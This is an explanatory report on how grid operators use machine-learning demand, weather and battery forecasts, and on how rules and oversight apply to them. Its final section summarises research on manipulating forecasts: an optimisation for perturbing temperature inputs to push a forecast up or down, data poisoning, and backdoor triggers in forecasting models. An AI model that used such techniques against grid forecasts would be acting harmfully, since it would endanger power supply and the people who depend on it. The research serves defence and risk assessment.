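# Machine-learning forecasts in power grid operation and the risk of their manipulation

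## How forecasts and optimisation decide which power plants run

A grid operator keeps an electricity system in balance and, in many regions, runs the wholesale market where power plants sell their output. It decides which plants run by feeding forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine into optimisation software, and its staff then use their judgement to adjust the result. Many of those forecasts come from machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data. Some of the models' inputs, especially weather forecasts, come from outside the control room. Forecast manipulation means deliberately altering a forecast, its inputs or the model's training data to mislead whoever acts on the forecast. The potential harm depends on when in the working day the operator uses the forecast and how long it has to correct it.

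Generators have to produce electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it, because most grids can store only a small part of a day's demand. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America, describes each connected grid as one large machine, with all its generators running in step. The machine's speed is its frequency, typically 60 cycles per second. Frequency rises when plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Some electric motors draw less power as frequency drops, which helps bring demand back into line with supply, but at a frequency below the target. A large enough deviation makes power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, and NERC (2019) warned that this could lead to widespread blackouts.

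### One day of operation

Most US operators run two linked markets, as FERC, the federal energy regulator, explains: a day-ahead market that produces an hourly schedule, and a real-time market that corrects it every few minutes. The details differ by region. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, makes a good example because it publishes its procedure. In the edition of its market manual that took effect in October 2025, PJM (2025) set out roughly this sequence:

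- At 11:00 on the day before, bidding closes. Plant owners have offered output at a price, and buyers have bid for the energy they expect to need. PJM runs its optimisation.
- By 13:30 PJM posts hourly schedules and prices, which bind the participants financially. Owners then have until 14:15 to revise their offers for real time.
- At 14:15 PJM runs a second commitment, this time using its own updated load forecast (a prediction of demand in megawatts), and adds plants if the first schedule looks too thin.
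- Further runs follow as forecasts change. PJM aims for 18:00, to prepare for the next morning's peak, and for 9:00 and 14:15 on the day itself, to prepare for the evening.
- Through the day, every five minutes, PJM recalculates how much each running plant should produce.

Forecasts of demand and renewable output both start from a weather forecast. Plants other than wind and solar must supply the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. If demand is 30,000 MW, wind output 8,000 MW and solar output 4,000 MW, the net load is 18,000 MW. A 3% error in the demand forecast is then 900 MW, or 5% of the net load.

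Several forecasts help decide which power plants run, though FERC's short account, in which the operator forecasts the next day's need and picks the cheapest mix, can suggest that there is only one. PJM's 11:00 run clears on the buyers' bids, which rest on many separate forecasts by utilities and other companies. PJM uses its own forecast mainly at 14:15, in a step meant to catch errors in the forecasts behind those bids. An error in one utility's forecast is therefore checked against PJM's forecast, but an error in PJM's forecast affects the check itself. PJM also screens the bids of companies that supply customers, but the limit is normally 1.3 times the company's recent share of the forecast peak, which would stop a typing mistake but let through an error of a few per cent.

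The five-minute run also relies on load and wind forecasts, because it plans for a moment eight to ten minutes ahead. It combines them with an estimate of the grid's present state, which other software typically recalculates from measurements every minute. The dispatcher enters several values of "load bias", a manual correction to the load forecast, and the software calculates a solution for each. PJM approves some of these solutions and sends the instructions to the plants.

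### The two optimisation problems

Unit commitment is the optimisation, usually run a day ahead, that decides which generators will be switched on. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, give a standard version. Simplified, and with net load in place of their plain demand, it reads:

minimise C(p) + S(u)

subject to, in every hour t:

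- Σ p(g,t) = N̂(t)
- u(g,t) · Pmin(g) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ u(g,t) · Pmax(g)
- Σ u(g,t) · Pmax(g) ≥ N̂(t) + R(t)

Here u(g,t) is 1 if generator g is on in hour t and 0 if it is off, and p(g,t) is its output in megawatts. C is the cost of running the plants and S is the cost of starting and stopping them. The sums run over all generators. The first line makes total output equal the forecast net load N̂(t). The second keeps each running plant between its minimum and maximum output. The third keeps spare capacity R(t) in reserve to cover forecast errors and plant failures. The full problem also limits the flow on each power line, how fast plants can change output, and how soon a plant may stop after starting or start again after stopping. Scheduling a hundred plants over 24 hours involves 2,400 interacting on-or-off choices.

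The forecast appears in the first and third lines, and can appear twice in the third. Chen and colleagues set the reserve at 3% of forecast demand, a common simplification, so a forecast that is too low also reduces the reserve meant to cover the error. At a forecast of 9,000 MW, the reserve is 270 MW. If demand turns out 4% higher, the shortfall is 360 MW, which is more than the reserve. In practice, each plant adds a large block of capacity, so the operator often has more spare capacity than the rule requires, but this isn't guaranteed.

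Economic dispatch takes the list of running plants as given and sets their output at least cost:

minimise C(p) + V · s

subject to:

- Σ p(g) + s = N
- Pmin(g) ≤ p(g) ≤ Pmax(g), for every plant that is on

N is the current net load and s is load shedding, the demand the operator must disconnect because the running plants cannot meet it. V is the cost assigned to each megawatt shed, set very high so that shedding is a last resort. Line limits also apply. Chen and colleagues use actual demand for N. PJM's version uses a forecast a few minutes old, which is close to actual demand on most days. The day-ahead forecast is not in this formula, but it still affects the result because it determined which plants the formula includes.

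### Why an early error is harder to undo

Power plants take from minutes to more than twelve hours to go from cold shutdown to full output, according to *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Most hydroelectric turbines need less than ten minutes. Most combined-cycle gas plants, which pair a gas turbine with a steam turbine, need one to twelve hours. Almost all nuclear plants and some coal plants need more than twelve hours. Start-up time is separate from ramp rate, the speed at which a plant already running can change its output.

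In a hypothetical system, the running plants can supply 1,200 MW, quick-starting turbines can add 30 MW, and a steam plant needs 14 hours to start. The day-ahead forecast for the 18:00 peak is 1,160 MW. Adding 3% reserve brings the requirement to about 1,195 MW, so the operator leaves the steam plant off. At noon, a new forecast puts the peak at 1,250 MW, which means the first was about 7% too low. The steam plant would have had to start eight hours earlier to be ready for the peak, and everything else at full output supplies only 1,230 MW. The operator must cover the remaining 20 MW with power from neighbouring grids or reductions by willing customers, or else disconnect some customers. It has no reserve left if a plant fails.

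Suppose the correct plants are running but one five-minute demand forecast is 20 MW too low. Frequency dips slightly, reserves respond, and the next dispatch run starts from fresh measurements. A single plant that can ramp at 5 MW a minute then closes the gap in four minutes, before the following run.

This is why operators sometimes commit plants even earlier than the day-ahead market. Since Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States in December 2022, PJM has scheduled some plants ahead of that market when it forecasts an emergency, although forecasts are least certain that early. *M-11 Updates* (D'Antonio, 2026), a presentation to PJM's members, states that plants needing more than 24 hours' notice or start-up time must make binding offers at that point.

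Slow-starting plants make up a shrinking part of the fleet. EIA found that only 4% of the US generating capacity added from 2010 to 2019 needs more than half a day to reach full output. But start-up time understates the lead time of gas plants, which also have to order fuel. PJM schedules its later commitment runs before the gas pipelines' ordering deadlines, and the run for the morning peak comes before a 20:00 deadline the previous evening. Even a gas turbine that can start within an hour may therefore depend on a forecast made the evening before.

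### Locational prices and the people who forecast them

The same optimisation also produces prices. A locational price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a given point of the network, and PJM divides it into the costs of energy, congestion and power lost along the lines. Suppose a plant in the west can produce at $25 per megawatt-hour and one in the east at $60. While the line between them has spare capacity, the western plant supplies both places and the price in each is $25, ignoring losses. Once the line is full, one more megawatt-hour in the east has to come from the eastern plant, so the eastern price rises to $60 even though the cheaper plant could produce more. A forecast error large enough to change whether a line is full in the schedule therefore affects prices as well as which plants run.

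Many people need to forecast these prices. A battery owner earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and so must predict when those hours will come. A factory that can shift its work can save money by running in the cheap hours, and PJM lets buyers set a price above which they would rather not consume. Traders in PJM can also place "virtual" bids, which involve no physical power. A trader sells at the day-ahead price and buys back at the real-time price, or does the reverse, and profits by correctly forecasting the difference.

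Operators have to anticipate how batteries will respond to price forecasts, because a thousand batteries acting on the same forecast will change the net load that the operators are trying to predict. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists a tool for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads among ERCOT's current uses of machine learning.

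### What a load forecasting model does

A load forecasting model is a formula that uses recent demand, weather (mostly temperature) and the calendar to predict demand in megawatts for a future hour, either for a whole system or for a single location. To train the model, software adjusts the formula's coefficients using past data until the gap between the predictions and the recorded demand stops shrinking.

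*Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998) works through an example using a year of hourly data from a utility in the US Southwest. The inputs included the day's high and low temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover, the day of the week, the season and the previous day's demand. The effect of each input varies. A warmer day raises demand in summer, when people use air conditioning, but lowers it in winter, when they need less heating. An extra degree has a different effect on a Sunday than on other days, and Sunday's demand is a poor predictor of Monday's.

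Demand forecasts are usually scored by their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). If a model forecasts 5,100, 3,960 and 5,820 MW and actual demand is 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 MW, its MAPE is (2% + 1% + 3%) ÷ 3 = 2%. MAPE ignores whether each forecast was too high or too low and averages over all hours, so a model with a low MAPE can still make a large error on a critical evening.

Regression, the older method, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. It can handle curves and interactions, but the analyst has to write them in: a squared temperature term, say, or a separate temperature slope for weekends. A neural network finds them during training. In the small network that McMenamin and Monforte used, the forecast is

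ŷ = B0 + B1·H1 + B2·H2 + …

where each H, or "node", is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and z is a weighted sum of all the inputs. As z grows, H climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. One rising S and one falling S can add up to a U, which is about the shape of demand against temperature over a year. And because every input sits inside the same exponential, the effect of each depends on the values of the others.

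The improvement was modest. For demand at 3 p.m., a carefully built regression had a MAPE of 1.90% and a network with three nodes about 1.7%, a difference of some 8 MW on a load of 4,000 MW. Adding nodes reduced the error on the training data but increased it on data held back for testing. With five nodes, the errors were 1.45% and 2.16%. On this evidence, a regression with the right terms added is nearly as accurate as the network. The claim in ERCOT's review that linear models fail to capture the nonlinear patterns of modern grids is fair for a plain straight line, but less so for such a regression. Two decades later, Chen and colleagues reported 1.58% for a larger network on Swiss data, though errors on different systems are not strictly comparable.

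Both kinds of model depend heavily on temperature to forecast accurately. In McMenamin and Monforte's network, each extra degree Fahrenheit in the day's high added about 50 MW to the summer forecast. A temperature input 4 °F too low would lower the forecast by roughly 200 MW, or 4% of a 5,000 MW load, more than twice the model's average error. In daily use, the temperature input is itself a forecast, and Chen and colleagues note that it mostly comes from external services.

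Utilities were already using neural networks to forecast load in the mid-1990s, well before the current AI boom. Papalexopoulos, Hao and Peng (1994), in *An implementation of a neural network based load forecasting model*, described a neural forecaster for the control centre of Pacific Gas and Electric in California. In 1995 engineers at Southern Methodist University and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reported in *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster* that 20 US utilities had installed their system and that several were using it in live operation. The system ran on an ordinary PC under MS-DOS. According to EPRI's *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks*, it needed the previous day's load and weather plus an hourly weather forecast, and it predicted load up to seven days ahead with errors of 2 to 4%. By the third version,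 Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam (1998), in *ANNSTLF-Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster generation three*, counted 35 utilities using it across the United States and Canada. McMenamin and Monforte observed in the same year that many analysts in the industry treated these models as black boxes, and that users often did not understand how they worked.

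## How grid operators use machine-learning forecasts, and which rules apply

Grid operators began using neural networks to forecast total demand in the 1990s, and have since extended machine learning to battery charge, flexible industrial loads and the weather. Some of these forecasts are in daily use, but many others are pilots or proposals, and several pilots ended before anyone in a control room relied on them. This matters because a manipulated forecast can do harm only where staff or software act on it. The rules also have gaps. The mandatory US security standards cover computers whose failure could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so much of day-ahead forecasting probably falls outside them.

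### Forecasts in daily use

In its 2025 review of machine learning, ERCOT describes two forecasting tools that it has deployed. One predicts how much energy batteries hold (their state of charge), both for each battery and for the whole Texas system. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which can cut their consumption quickly when prices rise.

A load forecast based mainly on temperature and the calendar works poorly for cryptocurrency mines and batteries. A mine may shut down on a hot afternoon, when a temperature-based forecast would show demand rising. A battery rated at 100 MW with 50 MWh left can run at full output for half an hour, so an operator who counts on that output throughout a two-hour evening peak will be short for the last 90 minutes.

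Both tools update every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and the next week in hourly steps. The two-hour forecast matches the timescale of economic dispatch, and the one-day forecast matches that of unit commitment. ERCOT's staff see the results in an internal web application, which they use to find and analyse problems in the market. ERCOT does not mention a direct link from the tools to the dispatch software.

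The main forecast is the average of seven models, most of which use decision trees. A decision tree sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hour is after 17:00 and whether the price is above $100, and has a number at the end of each branch. A random forest averages many trees, each of which learns from a different part of the data, and "bagging" works in much the same way. Three other methods (AdaBoost, gradient boosting and XGBoost) add models one at a time, and each new model concentrates on the errors that remain. The odd one out is support vector regression, which fits a curve and ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. The combined forecast is

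ŷ = (f1 + f2 + … + f7) / 7

where each f is one model's prediction. If six models predict that the batteries will hold 4,000 MWh and one predicts 3,300 MWh, the average is 3,900 MWh. Averaging dilutes one model's mistake, though not a mistake in data that all seven share.

For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series hour by hour and keeps a summary of the earlier hours. This suits a long freeze, in which a battery's charge on the third evening depends on how its owner used it on the first two. But rare events leave little training data. Texas had few grid batteries during the freeze of February 2021, so the records from that week are of little use for predicting how today's battery owners would behave in another freeze.

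### Pilots and proposals

PJM's experience shows that an accurate model may still not be used in the control room. In 2019, PJM set up a machine-learning team of volunteers who worked on projects alongside their regular jobs. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes the projects' outcomes.

One was a forecast of net interchange, the net power that flows between PJM and neighbouring grids. An error in it has the same effect as an error in the demand forecast. If demand is 90,000 MW and neighbours are due to send 2,000 MW, PJM's own plants have to supply 88,000 MW. If only 1,000 MW arrives, PJM is 1,000 MW short even though its demand forecast was correct. In tests, XGBoost forecast the flows across some of PJM's borders exceptionally well, and PJM planned to put the model into production. But the volunteer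 team had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project.

Forecasting models need maintenance because the relationship between their inputs and demand changes over time. From March to May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, PJM's weekday peak load fell by 10.4% on average. A model that still forecast 100,000 MW when demand was 89,600 MW would have overestimated demand by almost 12%. Walter and colleagues point out that accuracy often declines gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

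Another PJM project looked for unusual patterns in demand at individual points of the network. Staff could watch anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area, but they could not tell from the results how to respond, and PJM discontinued the work. PJM also tested models that sorted outage tickets, the notices that transmission companies file when they take equipment out of service. The models were meant to find tickets that involved bringing new equipment into operation. Each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM decided to leave the task to people.

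In 2024, Walter and colleagues described PJM's machine-learning work on load forecasting as continuing analysis. PJM's staff had presented experiments on five-minute demand at a FERC conference in 2023 and on hourly demand in 2024. They also noted that PJM had used some forms of AI for years, so its existing forecasts may already use machine learning.

ERCOT has a longer list of ideas it has not yet carried out, with assessments that it calls preliminary. Several would change what operators know about the next day:

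- A forecast of how demand will respond to prices, using meter data and live measurements from customers.
- A warning to operators when the weather resembles conditions that have produced large errors in the net load forecast.
- A forecast of plant breakdowns, from the relationship between past failures and outside conditions.
- A forecast of how much reserve and other backup the grid will need under stress, a quantity that ERCOT now calculates once a year.
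- Detection of companies that cut their demand during the four summer peaks that help set their transmission charges. A load forecast that ignores these cuts will be too high in exactly those hours.

It also suggests using machine learning to speed up the optimisation of network flows, which currently takes so long that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies.

Some of the proposals involve large language models, the technology behind chatbots. ERCOT suggests they could improve load forecasts by combining past demand and weather data with economic indicators, and could use news to estimate how outside events will affect demand and prices. This would add many more inputs from outside the control room, including text that anyone can publish. ERCOT recognises that such models have cybersecurity risks and are not reliable enough to be used alone in critical applications, and describes them as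 supporting tools that need expert oversight.

ERCOT faces obstacles similar to PJM's. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning models. The models also need continual tuning as the grid changes. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's output. When reliability is at stake, engineers are reluctant to act on a recommendation without knowing the reason for it.

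Other operators were exploring the technology in 2024. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, describes research into how AI could provide automated decision support in operations and planning. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group from 2022 to mid-2024 on how machine learning could affect network operation, partly because operators face more data and more mental strain.

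### Weather forecasts from outside suppliers

A utility can bring machine learning into its load forecast by buying a different weather forecast, without replacing its load model. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's largest power provider, is doing this with Google's weather model WeatherNext 2, in a project Google Cloud (2026) announced in September 2026. The project is further along than ERCOT's proposals but is still being rolled out. According to Utility Dive, a trade news site, Google is also helping the utility build a custom forecasting model to account for two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather.

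Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. WeatherNext 2 instead bases its predictions on patterns in past weather. It can produce hundreds of scenarios for up to 15 days ahead in under a minute. A utility can use these scenarios to estimate risk as well as the most likely temperature. If 30 out of 200 scenarios have a morning low under 20 °F, the estimated chance of such a morning is 15%, and the utility can decide whether to buy extra power in advance.

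Santee Cooper's finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree difference in temperature can change the utility's load by about 100 MW. On a freezing or scorching day, buying emergency power to cover that difference can cost up to $100,000 an hour, which implies a price of about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. If each degree had the same effect, a forecast three degrees too warm on a freezing morning, whether by accident or through manipulation, would leave the utility 300 MW short, at a cost of up to $300,000 an hour.

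According to Google Cloud, Santee Cooper aims to save up to $3 million a year, which equals the cost of a one-degree error in 30 of the most expensive hours. That target seems plausible, but nobody has yet measured the savings. The figures come from the buyer and the seller, and Power Magazine reported that Google Cloud hosted the media event where Wilson described the project.

The model may have limited benefit for day-ahead scheduling, judging by Google's own case for it. Raiford Smith, who leads Google Cloud's work with the power industry, said that physics-based forecasts do fairly well for the first 24 to 48 hours and then become much less accurate. Most unit commitment decisions fall within those two days. A better forecast for the following days would help more with ordering fuel, buying power ahead of a cold spell and starting the slowest plants. A utility also makes these decisions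 before it has more reliable forecasts to compare with the early one.

### How forecasts and judgement combine

Operators usually base decisions on several model forecasts, optimisation outputs and human judgement together, rather than following a single model from start to finish. This report calls this practice blended reliance. PJM's control room, for instance, includes meteorologists, reliability engineers, dispatchers and shift supervisors, who can apply their judgement when choosing a forecast, adjusting it and approving the resulting instructions.

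ERCOT publishes the hourly load forecasts from several models side by side and flags the one in use. Choosing one forecast can lead to a different decision than averaging them. Suppose three forecasts for 18:00 tomorrow are 10,000, 10,150 and 10,600 MW. Their average is 10,250 MW, but a forecaster who expects a cold front to arrive early may choose 10,600 MW. With a 3% reserve, the operator then needs about 10,920 MW of capacity, some 360 MW more than with the average, and may switch on another plant.

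The next adjustment, PJM's load bias, is made much closer to the time the electricity is used. If measured demand at 17:50 is 150 MW above the forecast and still rising, adding 150 MW to the next five-minute run increases the output scheduled from running plants, but it can't start a slow plant that the earlier schedule left off.

Operators also make manual adjustments for reasons other than correcting a forecast. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, calls these adjustments "imbalance conformance", and its market monitor reports on them regularly. CAISO's operators often raise the load figure in the hour-ahead run during the morning and evening, when solar output changes quickly, to secure more flexible capacity. An adjustment of 500 MW may therefore mean that the operator thinks the forecast is off by 500 MW, or that the operator accepts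 the forecast but wants a larger margin. An investigator would need to know the operator's reason to tell which.

Some events require much more judgement than a load bias. In 2022 a derecho, a long line of severe thunderstorms, left PJM with 16 transmission outages in the territory of American Electric Power, a large utility. PJM ordered the utility to disconnect some customers to prevent a chain of further failures. Walter and colleagues write that PJM's usual tools were designed for one potential failure and one overloaded part of the network at a time, but this event involved ten potential failures and several overloads. Researchers at PJM later developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to switch off. Their tests succeeded, but PJM's internal view was that an operator would still have to verify the plan before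 sending it to a transmission company.

Santee Cooper takes a similar position. Wilson said the utility wants to automate routine work but keep accountability and risk management with people. It did not immediately tell Utility Dive exactly which processes it would automate.

Accountability also depends on what the utility records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were limiting wider use. One expert in the article thought most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is an impression, so it doesn't reliably show how many utilities have the problem, but the problem would be serious if someone manipulated a forecast. To find out why a forecast was 5% too low,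 an investigator would need the weather data as it arrived, the model version, the original forecast and each manual change. If the utility had kept only the final forecast, the effect of false temperature data would look much like an ordinary forecasting error.

### NERC's mandatory standards and the 15-minute test

Companies that run the US high-voltage grid must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC approves these standards, and companies that break them can be fined. The standards require measures such as controlling access to important computers, installing security updates and planning for attacks.

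A computer or device is a covered asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment or systems that the reliable operation of the grid depends on. Misuse includes an attacker making a working system produce false results. Software that sends dispatch instructions every five minutes can easily meet this test. A short-term load forecast that feeds those instructions can also meet it if an error in the forecast could affect reliability before the next runs correct it.

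A forecasting system used only for the day ahead probably doesn't meet the 15-minute test on its own. If a false forecast enters PJM's 14:15 commitment run and leaves the grid short of power at 18:00 the next day, the harm comes almost 28 hours after the error. The 15-minute limit makes sense for identifying equipment that needs immediate protection, but it is a poor measure of how much damage a forecast can cause, because early errors are the hardest to undo.

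Some day-ahead systems are covered despite the limit. A forecasting server inside the same protected network as the control systems has to meet many CIP requirements because of its location, even if its failure would not cause harm for hours. An operator may also use the same software for five-minute and day-ahead forecasts. Whether a system is covered therefore depends on its design, so two operators with similar models could reach different answers.

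The CIP standards apply less directly to outside weather feeds. A company that supplies weather data does not become subject to CIP merely because a grid operator uses its forecasts. One CIP standard protects certain real-time data sent between control centres, but a weather company is not a control centre. An operator may have to protect the server that receives the feed, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter the data after it arrives but does not show that the temperatures were right when the supplier sent them.

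ERCOT warns that a new machine-learning application may use data that nobody previously considered sensitive, and that this data may need better security and backup once critical decisions depend on it. ERCOT also finds it difficult to use cloud computing, which other industries rely on to train large models, because the definitions in the CIP standards may need revision to accommodate protected systems in the cloud. The standards therefore affect where ERCOT can run a model, although they do not specify how accurate or resistant to manipulation the model must be.

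Another mandatory NERC standard requires the organisation that balances each area to have a next-day operating plan that covers expected demand and reserves, among other things. The organisation can choose its own forecasting method.

### Official advice on human oversight

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which is also not legally binding, advises that the human operator should have the final input. This fits PJM's practice, in which dispatchers approve solutions before sending instructions to plants. The advice is harder to apply in day-ahead scheduling. A person can approve a schedule for a hundred plants, but the schedule does not show which plants would have been on under a different load forecast. The operator would need to compare several forecasts, or rerun the optimisation with a higher load, for the approval to be an effective check.

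The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the development of principles, also voluntary, for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills explains the four principles for plant operators: understanding the technology, assessing each use before adopting it, establishing who is responsible for it, and building in human oversight and a safe way to continue without the AI.

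Wills recommends that staff check AI outputs against other sensors or operating information, monitor the model's inputs as well as its outputs, keep audit logs and set safe operating limits. A utility could apply these recommendations to forecasting by comparing each purchased temperature forecast with one from another supplier, and by preparing a simple load forecast to use if the main model fails. Wills also warns that staff who rely too heavily on automated recommendations may lose the skill to operate manually.

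The guidance treats AI that only informs decisions as generally less risky than AI that controls equipment. This is sensible for most uses, but a load forecast does not fit clearly into either group. It does not control equipment itself, yet the optimisation software uses it directly and may turn it into on-or-off decisions for many plants before a person looks at the result. An operator assessing the risk of a forecast should therefore also consider what the software does with it.

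PJM's account also suggests that it can be difficult to decide who in the organisation is responsible for checking training data. Walter and colleagues list weak control over access to AI systems as a cybersecurity risk, because an attacker with access could make a model less accurate. They list data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as a business risk. This classification is reasonable, since poisoned data may come through an ordinary supplier without any break-in, but it could lead the security and forecasting teams each to assume that the other will check the data.

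### New York's reporting order and the EU AI Act

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to order the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports are due within 60 days, or by about mid-November. The order is binding, but it requires only disclosure. The commission will use the reports to help decide what further regulation is needed.

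New York regulators are concerned that the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). An official at the state's Department of Public Service said the risks include failure and misconfiguration. The state's review of utilities' AI use covers machine learning as well as generative AI, so it should include a neural network that forecasts load, even if the utility has used it for years and never called it AI.

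The reports may still reveal little about the forecasts used to decide which plants run. WXXI News mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses of AI at utilities. A separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's wholesale market and dispatches its plants. Utilities' forecasts can influence bids in that market, but a list of utilities' AI systems would not necessarily include the system operator's own models.

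Connecticut may conduct a similar review. Its attorney general, William Tong, and consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, have asked the state's utility regulator for one, as WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reported in October. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved. Tong said that his office knows utilities are using AI but that the extent is not public. For now, the request places no duty on utilities. The question about vendors could be especially useful because it might show how many utilities depend on the same weather or forecasting company.

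The European Union's AI Act goes further than a reporting order. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply, but the main duties for these systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

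It is unclear whether a load forecast counts as a safety component. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A forecast used to find the cheapest schedule does not fit that description well, and the grid could hardly run without one. A model meant to warn of a coming shortage, like the net load risk tool that ERCOT has proposed, would fit it better.

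If a forecasting system falls into the high-risk category, its providers will have to design it to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate and secure. The security requirement includes, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. NERC's CIP standards contain no comparable requirement for the model itself.

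## The main views on how serious the risk is and what to do about it

Several groups of security researchers see forecast inputs as a serious weak point. Ordinary operating practice suggests that manipulation is a less serious risk, because grid operators already have to cope with bad forecasts. To reduce the risk, some researchers try to find and repair false data before a model uses it, while others assume that some false data will get through and try to limit its effect. These views are compatible in many respects, and the main disagreement is over whether a false forecast would go uncorrected for long enough to cause harm.

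### Forecast inputs as a weak point

Chen and colleagues argue that forecasters have pursued accuracy and largely overlooked security. An attacker who can't reach a utility's well-protected model may still be able to change the temperature forecasts it takes from outside sources. Chen and colleagues think this would be easier than attacking the software that estimates the grid's state, the usual target of false data injection, in which attackers replace genuine grid measurements with false ones.

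Their main point is that an accurate model isn't necessarily a robust one. In symbols, training solves this problem:

minimise over θ: (1/T) · Σ |f(X, θ) − L|

Here θ stands for the model's coefficients, X is the set of inputs for each hour, f is the forecast, L is the demand that followed, and T is the number of hours. An attacker solves a similar problem, but with the coefficients fixed and the temperatures free to change:

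minimise over X′: γ · f(X′, θ), with no temperature in X′ more than ε from its original value

Setting γ to 1 pushes the forecast down, and −1 pushes it up. The perturbation budget ε is the largest input change the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

A MAPE score measures errors on genuine inputs, so it doesn't show how far an attacker could move the forecast. Suppose models A and B both have a MAPE of 1.6%. Model A relies mostly on recent demand, and a temperature change of one degree Fahrenheit moves its forecast by 30 MW. Model B relies more on temperature, and the same change moves its forecast by 100 MW. A temperature feed that is 4 °F wrong would therefore shift A's forecast by 120 MW and B's by 400 MW.

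The type of harm depends on the direction of the forecast error. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), illustrates this with a toy system of two generators, in which a low forecast risks a shortage and a high one makes the operator pay to keep an unnecessary generator running. An attack could therefore raise costs without cutting off anyone's power.

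Later studies apply the argument to other decisions. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) covers the period after an outage, when a local utility reconnects customers in stages based on the demand it expects from each group. It calls the reliance on machine-learning forecasts, which use publicly sourced weather data, a "novel and critical vulnerability". It also notes that attackers can learn how a cloud forecasting service behaves by querying it, without breaking into the utility's network.

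*Mind the Intention* (2026) is about backdoors, a form of data poisoning that makes a forecasting model respond to a hidden trigger. The model can forecast normally until the trigger appears in its inputs. A standard accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor, because the test data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

The seriousness of the risk depends on whether an attacker can get access to the data behind the forecasts. Operators don't control the weather data they buy, but that alone doesn't show that an attacker could alter it, or could do so without the supplier's other customers noticing.

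### Ordinary safeguards as the main protection

The opposing view is that reserve capacity, repeated forecasts, fast-starting plants and operators' corrections will contain the effects of a bad forecast, whatever its cause. No operator or engineer seems to have publicly made this claim about manipulated forecasts, so the view given here is inferred from operating practice and from a related debate about attacks that manipulate electricity demand.

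Operators already plan for forecasts to be wrong. NERC's definition of operating reserve, reproduced in OpenEI's *Definition*, includes load forecasting error. Covering a 300 MW shortfall takes 300 MW of reserve, whether bad weather or an attacker caused it. In Texas, ERCOT's draft rules for 2026 (ERCOT, 2025) allow it to use one type of reserve to cover load forecast errors. The plants that provide this reserve must reach their required output within 30 minutes and sustain it for at least four hours, which would cover a typical evening peak.

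When an inaccurate forecast leaves demand above scheduled output plus reserve, quick-ramping generators must supply the rest, as *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) notes. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (2023) finds that when attackers switch large numbers of appliances on or off, operators can adjust generators if the change takes more than several minutes. A false load forecast doesn't change real demand, which still rises and falls over hours, so operators may have time to notice the mismatch.

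Grid operators are also used to overriding forecasts, in line with NERC's advice on human control. CAISO's *2025 fourth quarter report on market issues and performance* has a chapter on operators' load adjustments.

The closest published argument is *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). Earlier research had claimed that hackers could black out the western US grid by using internet-connected appliances to raise demand suddenly by 30%. Huang and colleagues replied that this work left out important protections, such as equipment that automatically disconnects some customers before generators start to shut down. They concluded that an attack through more than 8 million air conditioners might split a large grid into separate parts or force controlled disconnections, but that causing a complete blackout would be very difficult.

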